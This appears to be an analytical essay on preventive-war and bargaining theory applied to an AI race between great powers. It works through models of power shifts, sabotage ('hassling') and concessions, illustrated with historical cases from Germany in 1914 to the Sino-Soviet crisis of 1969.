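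Here the declining state fears a later war as well as a bad peace. Bas and Coe's model allows for that, because either side may be the next to gain an advantage. They find conditions under which war breaks out before anyone has the new weapon. In their earliest historical case, some Māori tribes in New Zealand bought muskets from European traders in the early nineteenth century and then tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. Bas and Coe argue that the armed tribes attacked partly to keep their advantage. A state that reached superintelligence first, and expected its rival to follow within a year or two, would have a similar motive.

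### Shifts that states choose to make

In the models so far, power shifts regardless of what anyone chooses. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro object that the most dangerous shifts usually result from a government's decision. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, illustrates their argument with two cases. The Japanese and German economies grew rapidly relative to the American economy in the 1980s, but neither country built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never considered them security threats. Iran's economy is not gaining on America's, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would make Iran safe from an American invasion for the first time.

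If a shift in power depends on a state's decision to arm, the threat of attack can prevent it. Suppose the rival can see every step of a weapons programme and would attack rather than let it finish. Starting a programme is then pointless, so no government does, and there is neither a shift nor a war. Debs and Monteiro conclude that war can happen only if the rival might miss some of the steps. A state that can hide its programme is tempted to finish it in secret. Its rival knows this, so it can't treat a lack of evidence as proof that there is no programme, and it may attack a state that doesn't have one.

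Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Levy notes that American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi nuclear capability as a primary rationale for the war. Inspectors later found that Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro can explain the invasion without assuming that American leaders were irrational. The United States could not be sure what Iraq was doing and expected to win easily, so even a modest suspicion could justify attacking. They conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target a state that is not arming, because few states will dare to arm. Iraq is an imperfect test, since some American officials wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein whatever weapons he had.

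AI resembles both Japan's growth and Iran's nuclear programme. Companies build data centres and better models to make money, and they would do so even if no government cared about military power. But a government can also decide to take over the leading projects, or to set most of the country's computing power to work on making AI systems that improve themselves. Rivals can photograph the buildings from space but can't easily tell what is running inside. Debs and Monteiro's argument depends on a government having this kind of choice and its rivals being unsure what it has chosen. But a war between the United States and China could be far more destructive than one with Iraq, because each can destroy the other's cities and Iraq could not destroy American ones. A suspicion strong enough to justify attacking Iraq would therefore fall far short of justifying an attack on either of them.

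### Bargaining over power itself

A rising state could avoid attack by agreeing to gain less power. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) adds this option to a two-period version of the model. The two states divide a territory as before, but they also divide the military resources that determine who would win a war. In this version, fully informed states never go to war, however large or fast the coming shift. In the worked example, the rising state could give up enough strength that its rival's chance of winning a war fell only to 0.45, and the rival would then wait rather than attack.

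States have made bargains like this. After the First World War, the United States was building a fleet that would have overtaken Britain's. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, it accepted limits and scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux suggests that such bargains are more common than they look, because a state that expects a hostile reaction may decide not to build the weapons. This would be tacit restraint by the rising side, and it would leave little trace in the historical record.

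Chadefaux gives several reasons why the solution can fail, and most of them apply to AI. States can hand over ships or territory but usually can't give up knowledge or experience. An AI leader could dismantle chips, but its engineers would still know how to build the next system. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, also can't be divided, and if superintelligence arrives as a sudden jump, there may be no intermediate amount of it to trade. The hardest problem is that the same assets can bring both wealth and power. Chadefaux notes that China might refuse to slow its economic growth to reassure its neighbours. A country that expected AI to cure diseases and multiply its income would find it at least as hard to hold back.

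The rising state's patience also matters. If it cares less about the future than the declining state does, it will not make large concessions now to preserve peace later. A company or government racing to be first may well be this impatient.

Bas and Coe found that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. A late deal has to offer the state more, and it depends on the threat of immediate conflict. A state that expects a generous late offer will therefore refuse an early one and continue its programme. A leading AI power might likewise continue developing its AI until its concessions were worth the most, which is also when its rival would be most frightened.

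### What the fear of permanent subordination changes

In Fearon's model, a weakened state still has some leverage. When its chance of winning falls to 0.45, it is willing to wait because a later war would be worth 2.5 and its rival has to take that into account. Permanent subordination would remove this leverage. The lagging state could not renegotiate, wait for the leader to stumble, or find new allies and try again. It would also lose the chance to act later on better information, which is the main benefit of waiting in Bas and Coe's model.

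The worked example also assigns a value of zero to losing everything, although a government that expected to be overthrown would put the value far below zero. Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose a war that is bad for its country if fighting and winning improves the faction's chance of staying in office.

Suppose subordination is worth −L instead of zero, and the war cost is again 5. If the lagging state has a 0.5 chance of success today, war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5L − 5, or −0.5L. Peace brings one good year and then subordination, which is worth 1 − 0.9L. Attack is better when L is above 2.5. A strong enough fear of subordination can therefore make attack rational even where a high war cost seemed to guarantee restraint. But the fear must be much stronger when the war cost is higher. At a war cost of 20, twice the value of everything in dispute, L would have to exceed 40.

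However, fear of subordination does not make an attack rational unless attacking would make subordination less likely. If the lagging state has only a 0.1 chance of success today, war is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9L − 5, or −4 − 0.9L, while peace is still worth 1 − 0.9L. War is worse by 5 however terrible subordination would be, because the chance of subordination is 0.9 either way. A lagging state would be in roughly this position if it could not find the leader's most important data centres, or expected the leader to rebuild them within months.

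Real leaders may not reason so coolly. Levy cites psychological evidence that people take greater risks when they face losses, and that political leaders tend to run excessive risks to keep what they have. A frightened government might attack even if the calculation showed that its chance of success was too low. It might also look for something less destructive than war, such as sabotage that split one sudden shift into several smaller ones.

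## Whether limited sabotage prevents a larger war or provokes one

The political scientist Peter Schram (2021) showed in *Hassling* that low-level military operations can prevent a war, although officials and scholars often treat them as destabilising because a miscalculation could lead to one. He defines hassling as limited military action that slows a rival's rise without going to war. A declining state may be able to use it to shrink the coming shift in power instead of fighting before the shift arrives. If the shift becomes small enough, the rising state can again offer terms worth accepting.

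Schram's cases go beyond limited interference. In 2007, Israel disabled Syria's air defences with a cyberattack and then bombed a nuclear reactor that Syria was building. No war followed, but a similar strike on a data centre would break the limits that AI rivals now keep. His other two cases, American operations in Iraq from 1991 to 2003 and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014, both ended in full invasions that hassling may have delayed but did not prevent.

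### The choice between acceptance, sabotage and war

Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, sets out the choice in a model in which two states divide a prize worth 1.

1. The rising state decides how much to build up its future military strength.
2. The declining state sees the build-up and either accepts it, hassles the rising state, or goes to war before the new strength is ready.
3. If there is no war, the declining state offers a division of the prize.
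4. The rising state accepts the offer or fights with whatever strength the hassling has left it.

In the AI case, the leading state is the rising one, because its power is about to grow further.

The rising state's chance of winning a war is ρ now and ρ + t − h later, where t is the size of the build-up and h is the amount of hassling. The declining state loses h²/F by hassling, where F measures how good it is at hassling. The first disruptions add little to that loss and each further one adds more, so the declining state stops at h = F/2, for a net gain of F/4. It will therefore tolerate a build-up as large as the two sides' combined losses from fighting plus F/4. Without hassling, it would go to war over any build-up larger than those combined losses alone.

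Suppose the odds are even today, a war would reduce the declining state's payoff by 0.1 and the rising state's by 0.2, and the build-up would add 0.35 to the rising state's chance of winning. War now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the declining state. If it accepts the build-up, its rival will have a 0.85 chance of winning and will demand 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.65 of the prize. That leaves the declining state 0.35, so it prefers war. But if F is 0.4, the declining state can cut the build-up by 0.2 through hassling, which reduces its own payoff by 0.1. Its rival will then settle for 0.45, which leaves the declining state 0.55, or 0.45 after subtracting the 0.1 for hassling. It prefers this to the 0.4 it would get from war.

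### How much sabotage is enough

In the earlier worked example, a declining state's chance of winning was about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and it attacked because war was worth 3 and peace 1. Suppose the state can sabotage its rival, but doing so lowers its own payoff by 0.2. If sabotage means its chance of winning falls only to 0.45, peace is worth up to 3.25 − 0.2 = 3.05, and the state no longer wants war. If the chance still falls to 0.4, peace is worth at most 2.6, and the state attacks.

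Limited sabotage keeps the peace only while it slows the rival enough to hold the chance above the break-even point of about 0.444, which means preventing roughly 86% of the fall. Holding the chance at 0.4 would be a remarkable success for any intelligence service, but it would prevent only three quarters of the fall, and war would still follow.

A strong fear of subordination doesn't change this result much. Suppose the harm from war is 5, as it might be between nuclear powers, and the state values subordination at −5. War now is worth −2.5. Sabotage is worth up to about −2.1 if it holds the chance at 0.45, but only −2.8 if it holds it at 0.4.

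In a laboratory experiment, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022, *Preventive Wars*) had subjects play a two-stage bargaining game between a rising and a declining power, and found fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller. This supports the general direction of the theory, but it can't show how much a rival's progress would have to slow to satisfy a real government.

Sabotage may also postpone a shift without making it smaller. Engineers can repeat a ruined training run, and the result may be just as powerful. Suppose sabotage keeps the declining state's chance of winning at 0.5 for one more year, after which the fall to 0.1 is again a year away. The state gets up to 0.8 this year, after subtracting what it spends on sabotage, and can still fight next year on even terms. Together these are worth 3.5, so it waits. It will make the same choice every year while the sabotage works, and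 it will attack when the sabotage stops working. Years of successful sabotage could therefore look like stable restraint until the state suddenly attacks.

That delay could still be valuable, because the rival's project might fail for other reasons or the two governments might use the time to reach an agreement. But it only helps keep the peace if something else changes before the saboteur runs out of methods.

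### Why better sabotage can lead to more war

A state that is better at hassling has more reason to choose it over war, but Schram found that this can encourage its rival to take more risks. In his 2020 model, the rising state does not know exactly how able or willing the declining state is to hassle it. Syria, for example, knew that Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but probably did not know that Israel could disable Syrian air defences by hacking.

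Uncertainty about how well a rival can hassle restrains the rising state. A rival that is poor at hassling will go to war over a smaller build-up, so a rising state that wants to be sure of avoiding war has to build up less than it would if it knew its rival was capable. A capable rival therefore benefits from being mistaken for a weaker one.

Suppose the declining state visibly improves. In Schram's example, it has a 20% chance of being the less capable type and an 80% chance of being the more capable type, which the improvement helps much more. The table is derived from his numbers.

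| | Before the improvement | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Largest build-up that avoids war with both types | 0.625 | 0.65 |
| Largest build-up that avoids war with the more capable type only | 0.675 | 0.825 |
| Rising state's expected payoff from the smaller build-up | 0.395 | 0.17 |
| Rising state's expected payoff from the larger build-up | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Chance of war | 0 | 20% |
| Payoff to the more capable declining state | 0.45 | 0.40 |

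Before the improvement, the rising state gains too little from the larger build-up to risk war. Afterwards, a capable rival would undo most of the smaller build-up, so the rising state chooses the larger one and accepts the risk. Both states end up worse off, except that the less capable type of rival gets 0.40 either way.

Schram calls this emboldening. He also found that an improvement in hassling can harm the declining state without causing war, by making that state more predictable. If the less capable type catches up with the more capable one, the rising state has less reason to be cautious. In another of his examples, the rising state increases its build-up from 0.625 to 0.7, and the more capable declining state's payoff falls from 0.525 to 0.475. In his model, these are the only two ways a public improvement in hassling can hurt at least one type of declining state while helping none.

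Schram uses emboldening to explain why Saddam Hussein kept weapons inspectors out of Iraq before 2003. In 1998 the United States had responded to a similar refusal with four days of bombing. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike, and that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses. In a recorded conversation, one of his advisers predicted that the Americans would use air strikes rather than troops because of their experience in Somalia. On this account, because the United States was skilled at limited strikes, Saddam thought an invasion was less likely and took less care to avoid one.

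Debs and Monteiro attributed the same war to American uncertainty about Iraq, while Schram attributes it to what Iraq could not foresee about the United States. Both may be right. But Saddam had reasons to lie to his captors, and Schram acknowledges that nobody can know what he would have done if the United States had been less effective at bombing.

Better hassling does not always backfire. If it took so little effort and worked so well that it reliably destroyed a rival's investment, the rival might not invest at all. An improvement kept secret never harms the state that makes it. If the improvement also makes the declining state better off in a full-scale war, even the less capable type gains, so the overall harm does not arise. In some cases a public improvement reduces the chance of war.

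Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that such deterrence requires clear red lines and a credible ability to carry out the threat, for instance by corrupting a training run. A lagging state would therefore want its rival to know how good it was at sabotage. This is awkward for the proposal, because a leader that concluded it risked only a few ruined runs might plan for those losses and press on. It might then find that the lagging government was less willing to stop at sabotage than it had assumed.

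### Burning value and learning intentions

In Schram's model, hassling works by slowing the rising state's growth in power. *Hassling as Money Burning* argues that low-level conflict can prevent war even if it is inconclusive, because it reduces what the winner of a war would gain. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, apply the idea to trade. In their model, a rising state keeps trade barriers it could remove, and those barriers would outlast a war. They don't change the size of the shift in power, but they reduce what the declining state could gain by fighting.

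Suppose, in the earlier example, that barriers destroy 60% of the prize's value each year, and that they would last forever after a war but only one year under peace. War now would be worth 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 0 to the declining state and peace 0.4, so it would not attack. The rising state loses some value in the first year but later gains a full prize on much better terms. Liu and Wen show that it will accept this first-year loss only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting would be large enough.

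Liu and Wen use the model to explain why the United States tolerated China's rise until after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Joining removed many barriers, which made the market more valuable and sped up the shift in power. The United States began a trade war in 2018. However, Liu and Wen also point to the end of the Cold War and China's more assertive foreign policy under Xi Jinping, so the case does not isolate the effect of the barriers.

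The idea applies poorly to AI. Destroying value discourages a state that would fight to win a prize. But a lagging state that feared subordination would fight to avoid it, and making the leader's AI industry less valuable would not reduce that fear. To do that, sabotage would have to reduce the leader's future power over the lagging state.

Limited conflict might also help a declining state learn what a rising rival wants. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) models a declining state that is unsure whether the rising state's goals are compatible with its own. If cooperation would persuade the declining state to leave it alone, even a hostile rising state has good reason to cooperate until it is strong. Some containment short of war reduces the reward for this pretence, which makes cooperation more believable. The declining state can then learn enough to avoid preventive war even when the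 shift in power is large. In the model, rational preventive war happens only when the rising state's goals are known to be incompatible with the declining state's.

*Putting Yourself Out There*, a 2025 conference paper by Schram and Yoder, combines this approach with hassling. In the model, the rising state knows its own intentions and chooses how far to challenge its rival, which determines how much power shifts. The declining state can respond with anything from inaction to full-scale war. Because limited responses are available, it does not resort to war, and a rising state with friendly intentions can show them by holding back. Schram and Yoder find that the declining state can be better off if its rival is free to attempt a costly rise, because the rival's choice reveals something about its intentions.

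For AI, this suggests that a lagging state should watch what the leader gives up under mild pressure. For example, a leader might keep its most capable system out of military use even after its rival had ruined a training run. But the leader's good intentions today are less reassuring if its lead will be permanent. Yoder's result also gives little reassurance if the lagging government has already decided that the leader is hostile.

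### Root's games of the AGI race

Root (2026), in the RAND publication *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China, beginning with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but each state does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Sabotage is wasteful in both this game and Schram's, but in Schram's it can prevent a larger waste because war is also an option.

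Root then adds "wonder weapons", which might come from an AGI breakthrough. Both these weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike increase the incentive to compete and make the relationship less stable. These results support the fear that restraint would weaken as one side neared a decisive advantage.

He also finds that repeating the game makes matters worse, whereas repetition makes cooperation possible in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The ordinary result assumes that players start each round on the same terms. In a technological race, a state that falls behind one year starts the next in a worse position, and a state that successfully sabotages its rival may keep the benefit for a long time. Whether repetition helps or harms therefore depends on whether advantages accumulate.

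In Root's last extension, the race also creates dangers for both states, including misuse of AI, systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and the spread of dangerous capabilities to others. As these risks accumulate, they can create conditions for the states to cooperate on preventing that spread. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. Once the harm from racing exceeds certain levels, pausing is in a state's own interest. The leader can pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

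*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues instead that the expected cost of a catastrophe, however large, does not affect when a state decides to deploy its AI. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to hold back. In the paper's AGI race, waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely, because the rival will continue anyway. A state that waits also loses everything if the rival's system works as intended.

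The two sides make different assumptions about what the rival does when a state waits. Shared danger is a reason for restraint only if the rival would also slow down, because otherwise holding back does not reduce the danger. Sabotage could make waiting safer, because a state able to halt its rival's project could stop racing without being overtaken. But that state could also halt the rival's project and continue its own.

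### Whether AI fits the models

A lagging state has to know how much its sabotage has achieved. In the worked example, suppose the state can't tell whether sabotage will hold its chance of winning at 0.45 or only at 0.4. If it thinks the two are equally likely, sabotage has an expected value of about 2.8, and the state attacks. It would wait only if it were at least about 89% sure of the better result. Few intelligence services could be that sure about an AI programme. They might confirm that a training run had failed without knowing whether the engineers had lost a week or a year, or whether a second run was under way elsewhere.

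Limited sabotage might also miss the decisive work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that if a dangerous system required only a little further training of an existing model, other states could have very little warning and might be unable to stop it. Delaying the largest data centre by months would then matter less than it appeared to.

The leader can respond to sabotage by hardening its defences. Schram notes that a target can repair a weakness once it detects a cyberattack, so a state may save its best methods for later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that states could run out of methods as each side uses them and strengthens its security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI could improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. A lagging state that saw its methods disappearing would be in the position described above, where sabotage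 had postponed war but was about to stop working.

The kind of defence also matters. Better staff screening and more secure software make sabotage harder but don't stop missiles. A leading state that protected itself only against spies and hackers would take away the lagging state's milder option and leave it with the most dangerous one.

The threat of sabotage could also speed up the leader's progress. In Schram's model, the rising state knows that its rival will undo part of its build-up, so it builds more than it expects to keep. An AI leader could do the same by running important training jobs in several places at once, or by giving a project more computing power than it needs. If the sabotage then worked less well than the lagging state expected, the leader would advance faster than it would have without the threat.

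Schram's results do not assume that low-level conflict can escalate by accident. Suppose, in the worked example, that sabotage would hold the chance at 0.45 but might provoke the victim into an immediate war on even terms. Sabotage would still be better than attacking as long as the risk of provoking that war was below 20%. If a warning let the victim fight on better terms, the acceptable risk would be smaller. A state that doubted that its sabotage would work and expected a violent reaction might prefer to attack without warning, if it acted at all.

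## Great powers facing a rival's rise, 1914 to 1983

In theory, a government that expects a rival to overtake it should weigh how large, fast and lasting the shift will be, what it would lose by attacking, and whether milder measures would help. Six twentieth-century cases show how leaders judged these things in practice. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 went to war. The United States let the Soviet Union and then China become nuclear powers. The Soviet Union threatened China in 1969 without attacking its nuclear sites, and after 1983 it answered an American plan for missile defences in space with diplomacy and new weapons.

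The table gives each situation as leaders saw it at the time.

| Case | Size and speed of the shift | Expected to last? | Expected cost of attacking | Lesser means | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Russia and France together too strong by about 1917 | Yes | A European war, perhaps a long one | A larger army, diplomacy | War |
| Japan, 1941 | Oil gone in about two years, navy far behind by 1944 | Yes | War with a much richer country | Accepting American terms | War |
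| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–54 | End of the atomic monopoly, then a large Soviet arsenal | Yes | Loss of Western Europe, later bombs on American cities | Rearmament, alliances | No attack |
| United States and China, 1961–64 | A first bomb within a few years, then a small arsenal | Yes | Retaliation in Asia, political isolation | Sabotage, trade controls, promises to allies | No attack |
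| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | A tiny arsenal that would grow | Yes | An endless land war | Threats, talks, more troops on the border | Threats, then talks |
| Soviet Union and American missile defence, from 1983 | Possible loss of the power to retaliate, but not before about 2000 | Doubtful | Nuclear war | Talks, better missiles, anti-satellite weapons | Talks and countermeasures |

### Germany in 1914

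Germany's military leaders were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come but, as Levy notes, they feared that by 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and its ally France together. They planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia, which they expected to assemble its army slowly. But Russia was building railways that would speed this up, and a programme it adopted in 1914 would enlarge its peacetime army by about two fifths. The German general staff had no alternative plan, and the existing one would no longer work once the railways and the larger army were complete.

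Germany had tried to keep up by enlarging its army in 1913, but France and Russia responded by enlarging theirs. According to a later account by Foreign Minister Gottlieb von Jagow, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a preventive war while Germany could still win. Jagow refused. Moltke did not expect an easy victory. Years earlier, he had warned the Kaiser that the next war would be long and exhausting.

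In June 1914 an assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne. Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia, although Russia was likely to defend it. Historians still disagree about how far fear of Russia explains Germany's promise. Levy agrees with the German historian Fritz Fischer that German leaders wanted war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Fischer's evidence included a meeting in December 1912 at which Moltke called war unavoidable and said "the sooner the better". Fischer also believed that Germany's leaders wanted to dominate Europe, which goes well beyond preventing decline.

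His critics reply that Germany did little to prepare for war after the 1912 meeting. Some think the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hoped that Austria could crush Serbia while Russia stood aside, and knowingly risked a larger war. This fits his attempt on the night of 29 July to make Vienna negotiate, after Britain warned that it might not stay neutral. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads the responsibility across several governments, including those of Russia and France. Bethmann said in 1918 that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense", because the generals had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time.

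The same generals had the same fear in 1912 and 1913, and Germany stayed at peace. The fear therefore doesn't explain the war by itself, but it probably made German leaders much more willing to gamble once a crisis began over something else. A dispute over Taiwan could be such a crisis if one government already believed that it was running out of time in AI. A rising state also isn't always careful to avoid provoking the one it is overtaking. Levy asks why Russia confronted Germany in 1914 when it would have been stronger by waiting.

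### Japan in 1941

By 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years, and it bought most of its oil from the United States. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the Americans froze Japan's assets and in effect cut off the oil. Japan had about two years of oil in reserve. The United States was also building a far larger fleet, and Japanese planners expected their own navy to fall from about 70% of American strength in 1941 to about 30% by 1944.

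Japan's leaders hoped that Germany would win in Europe and that the Americans would accept a compromise. They did not expect to conquer the United States. The navy's commanders promised early victories but could not say how a long war would end. Prime Minister Hideki Tojo told a conference before the emperor in November 1941 that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing.

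Weaker states rarely start preventive wars against rivals that are pulling further ahead, because they would probably lose. Levy treats Japan as an important exception and cites the political scientist Dale Copeland. Copeland argues that Japan's leaders expected economic and military decline once trade restrictions cut them off from resources, and chose war as the lesser evil.

Japan had an alternative to war. The Americans wanted it to withdraw from China and Indochina, and it might have recovered its oil supply by agreeing. But the army believed withdrawal would throw away everything it had fought for. Japan's fear of decline was therefore inseparable from its determination to keep an empire, and a government with more modest aims could have faced the same embargo without going to war.

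Of the six, Japan most resembles a state that is behind in AI and cannot buy the best chips. The embargo put pressure on Japan and also contributed to the decline its leaders feared, so they had a deadline to act. But a country short of advanced chips can make worse ones at home and still defend itself, while a navy cannot sail without oil.

### The United States and the Soviet bomb

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, earlier than most American forecasters had expected. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg used declassified records from 1949 to 1954 to show how much the coming loss of superiority troubled American officials. He found that interest in preventive war went well beyond a few outspoken generals.

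The US government publicly disowned the idea of preventive war. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in August 1950 that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, the State Department repudiated his speech. A week or so later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week.

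The opportunity to attack the Soviet Union first was less attractive than it looks in hindsight. In May 1949 a committee set up by the American Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. By June 1950 the United States had nearly three hundred bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them, while the Soviet Union could reach American soil only with one-way flights or smuggled weapons. But bombers could not stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe, as Truman's advisers noted in NSC 68, a secret policy review of April 1950. They added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

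That military objection weakened as the American arsenal grew, and the debate continued under President Eisenhower. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, he wrote to his secretary of state that permanent readiness for nuclear war might become too heavy a burden. In that case, he wrote, the country might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best available moment. The next year a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet arsenal became too dangerous. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, condemned the idea as contrary to the nation's principles.

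Eisenhower also rejected preventive war. In June 1954 he asked a gathering of officers what they would do with a victory that left the region from the Elbe to Vladivostok devastated, starving and without a government. By early 1955 official U.S. policy ruled out both preventive war and acts intended to provoke war.

Several reasons favored restraint at the same time, which makes them hard to rank. Doubt that an attack would work mattered most before about 1951. The likely fate of Western Europe and moral objections mattered throughout, though nobody can say whether moral objections alone would have been enough if victory had looked easy. Levy cites the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought that Americans would support really bold action only out of "great anger or great fright", and that an enemy's growing strength would not frighten them enough.

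American leaders also did not think that a Soviet bomb would put the United States at Moscow's mercy. They had other ways to respond. Between 1950 and 1953 the United States more than tripled its defence spending, stationed more troops in Europe and developed the hydrogen bomb.

### American plans against China's bomb

China's nuclear programme alarmed John F. Kennedy more than the Soviet one had alarmed Truman, although China was much weaker. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, told the director of the CIA in January 1963 that the president thought a nuclear China would be intolerable and wanted to be ready to act.

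Bundy later described these discussions as mere talk, but Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that officials had drawn up plans. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed possible measures ranging from propaganda and sabotage to a blockade, conventional air attack and a single tactical nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, who had directed the firebombing of Japan, called overt force "unrealistic". He warned that China might break any promise it made under pressure, and that a unilateral American attack could lead to retaliation and escalation. He thought Soviet cooperation might decide whether China gave in quickly or fought back.

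Kennedy therefore tried to recruit the Soviet Union, which had fallen out with China. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Premier Nikita Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest, saying that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. Burr and Richelson suggest that he could not afford to be caught plotting against a fellow communist state.

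The Americans also considered using Taiwan, whose government still hoped to retake the mainland. In September 1963, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid with American transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly so far inland without being shot down. He had approved the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs two years earlier and did not want another operation based on hope.

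Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, wrote the first thorough analysis of a Chinese bomb's likely effects. In October 1963 he concluded that it would not change the balance of military power in Asia for the indefinite future, because the United States could strike China far harder than China could strike back. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his judgment that Chinese long-range missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry". The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, notes that the State Department also understood that the bomb would help China deter attacks on its territory.

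In April 1964 Johnson examined an attack itself and found little to recommend it:

- American bombers would need a great many flights to destroy the sites completely, and a hundred-man sabotage team could do serious damage but not finish the job.
- The United States might not have found all the sites.
- Success would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences.
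- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.
- Much of the world would regard the attack as unprovoked aggression.

Johnson saw one large benefit, that India and Japan would have less reason to build their own bombs. George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, argued later that year that Johnson had given this too little weight. He also thought Johnson had underestimated the danger, since losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China.

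On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed to let China's first nuclear test go ahead rather than attack unprovoked and alone. They would reconsider if fighting with China broke out for other reasons, and they wanted to approach Moscow once more. Johnson accepted this. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, that Chinese nuclear weapons did not matter against either superpower. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

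The title of The Diplomat's article credits Robert Johnson's study with preventing a war. Burr and Richelson are more cautious. The secretary of state liked the study, but Kennedy probably never saw it, and nobody knows whether President Johnson read the later analysis of an attack. Bundy found a summary of the earlier study too reassuring and remained drawn to the use of force. President Johnson was also seven weeks from an election in which he was running as the peace candidate, and he wanted to keep China out of the Vietnam War. Leaders could find reasons to wait whether or not they thought the threat was tolerable, provided they had no partner for an attack and no confidence that it would succeed.

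Errors in American intelligence made an attack even less likely to succeed than officials realised. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium and believed that a site at Baotou contained a plutonium reactor. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Robert Johnson thought that plant might never be finished, but it had produced its first suitable uranium by mid-January 1964. A raid limited to Baotou would have missed the source of the bomb's uranium. As late as August, the CIA did not expect a test before the end of the year.

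### Soviet threats to China in 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union had more reason to worry about China than the United States had in 1964. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri River. Gerson (2010) argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao Zedong meant to deter future Soviet aggression with one limited attack. Soviet leaders concluded that a state willing to attack a much stronger neighbour might do anything. They struck back on 15 March with tanks, aircraft and about 10,000 artillery rounds.

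The CIA estimated that China then had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers. A Soviet first strike might have destroyed them all, but the chance of doing so would fall as China built more. Soviet broadcasts in Mandarin described what nuclear rockets could do, and Soviet bombers practised strikes on Chinese nuclear sites. In August Boris Davydov, a Soviet embassy official in Washington whom the National Security Archive identifies as a KGB officer, asked an American diplomat what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed those sites.

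American officials disagreed about what the question meant. The State Department put the chance of an attack at "substantially less than fifty-fifty", because the Soviets could not be sure of destroying every weapon and might start a prolonged war. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, took the danger more seriously and noted that the Soviets would not ask such things lightly.

Gerson finds no evidence that Moscow seriously considered a nuclear strike, although it may have given more thought to a conventional one. According to Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, Defence Minister Andrei Grechko wanted to use multi-megaton bombs to end the Chinese threat for good. Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, replied that a massive attack would mean world war, and that a few bombs could hardly annihilate so large a country, which would fight on. Shevchenko's memoir is weak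 evidence for a secret debate, but other accounts agree that Soviet leaders feared an invasion by millions of Chinese soldiers much more than China's few missiles.

Chinese leaders encouraged that fear. In September Premier Zhou Enlai told his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Kosygin, that China would treat an attack on its nuclear bases as war and fight to the end. He also tried to make an attack seem unnecessary by saying that the Soviets knew how little China's arsenal could do and that China was too busy with its own upheavals to want a war. The leading side in an AI race might offer its rival a similar mix of warning and reassurance, but if it were close to superintelligence, it could not honestly say that its capability was small.

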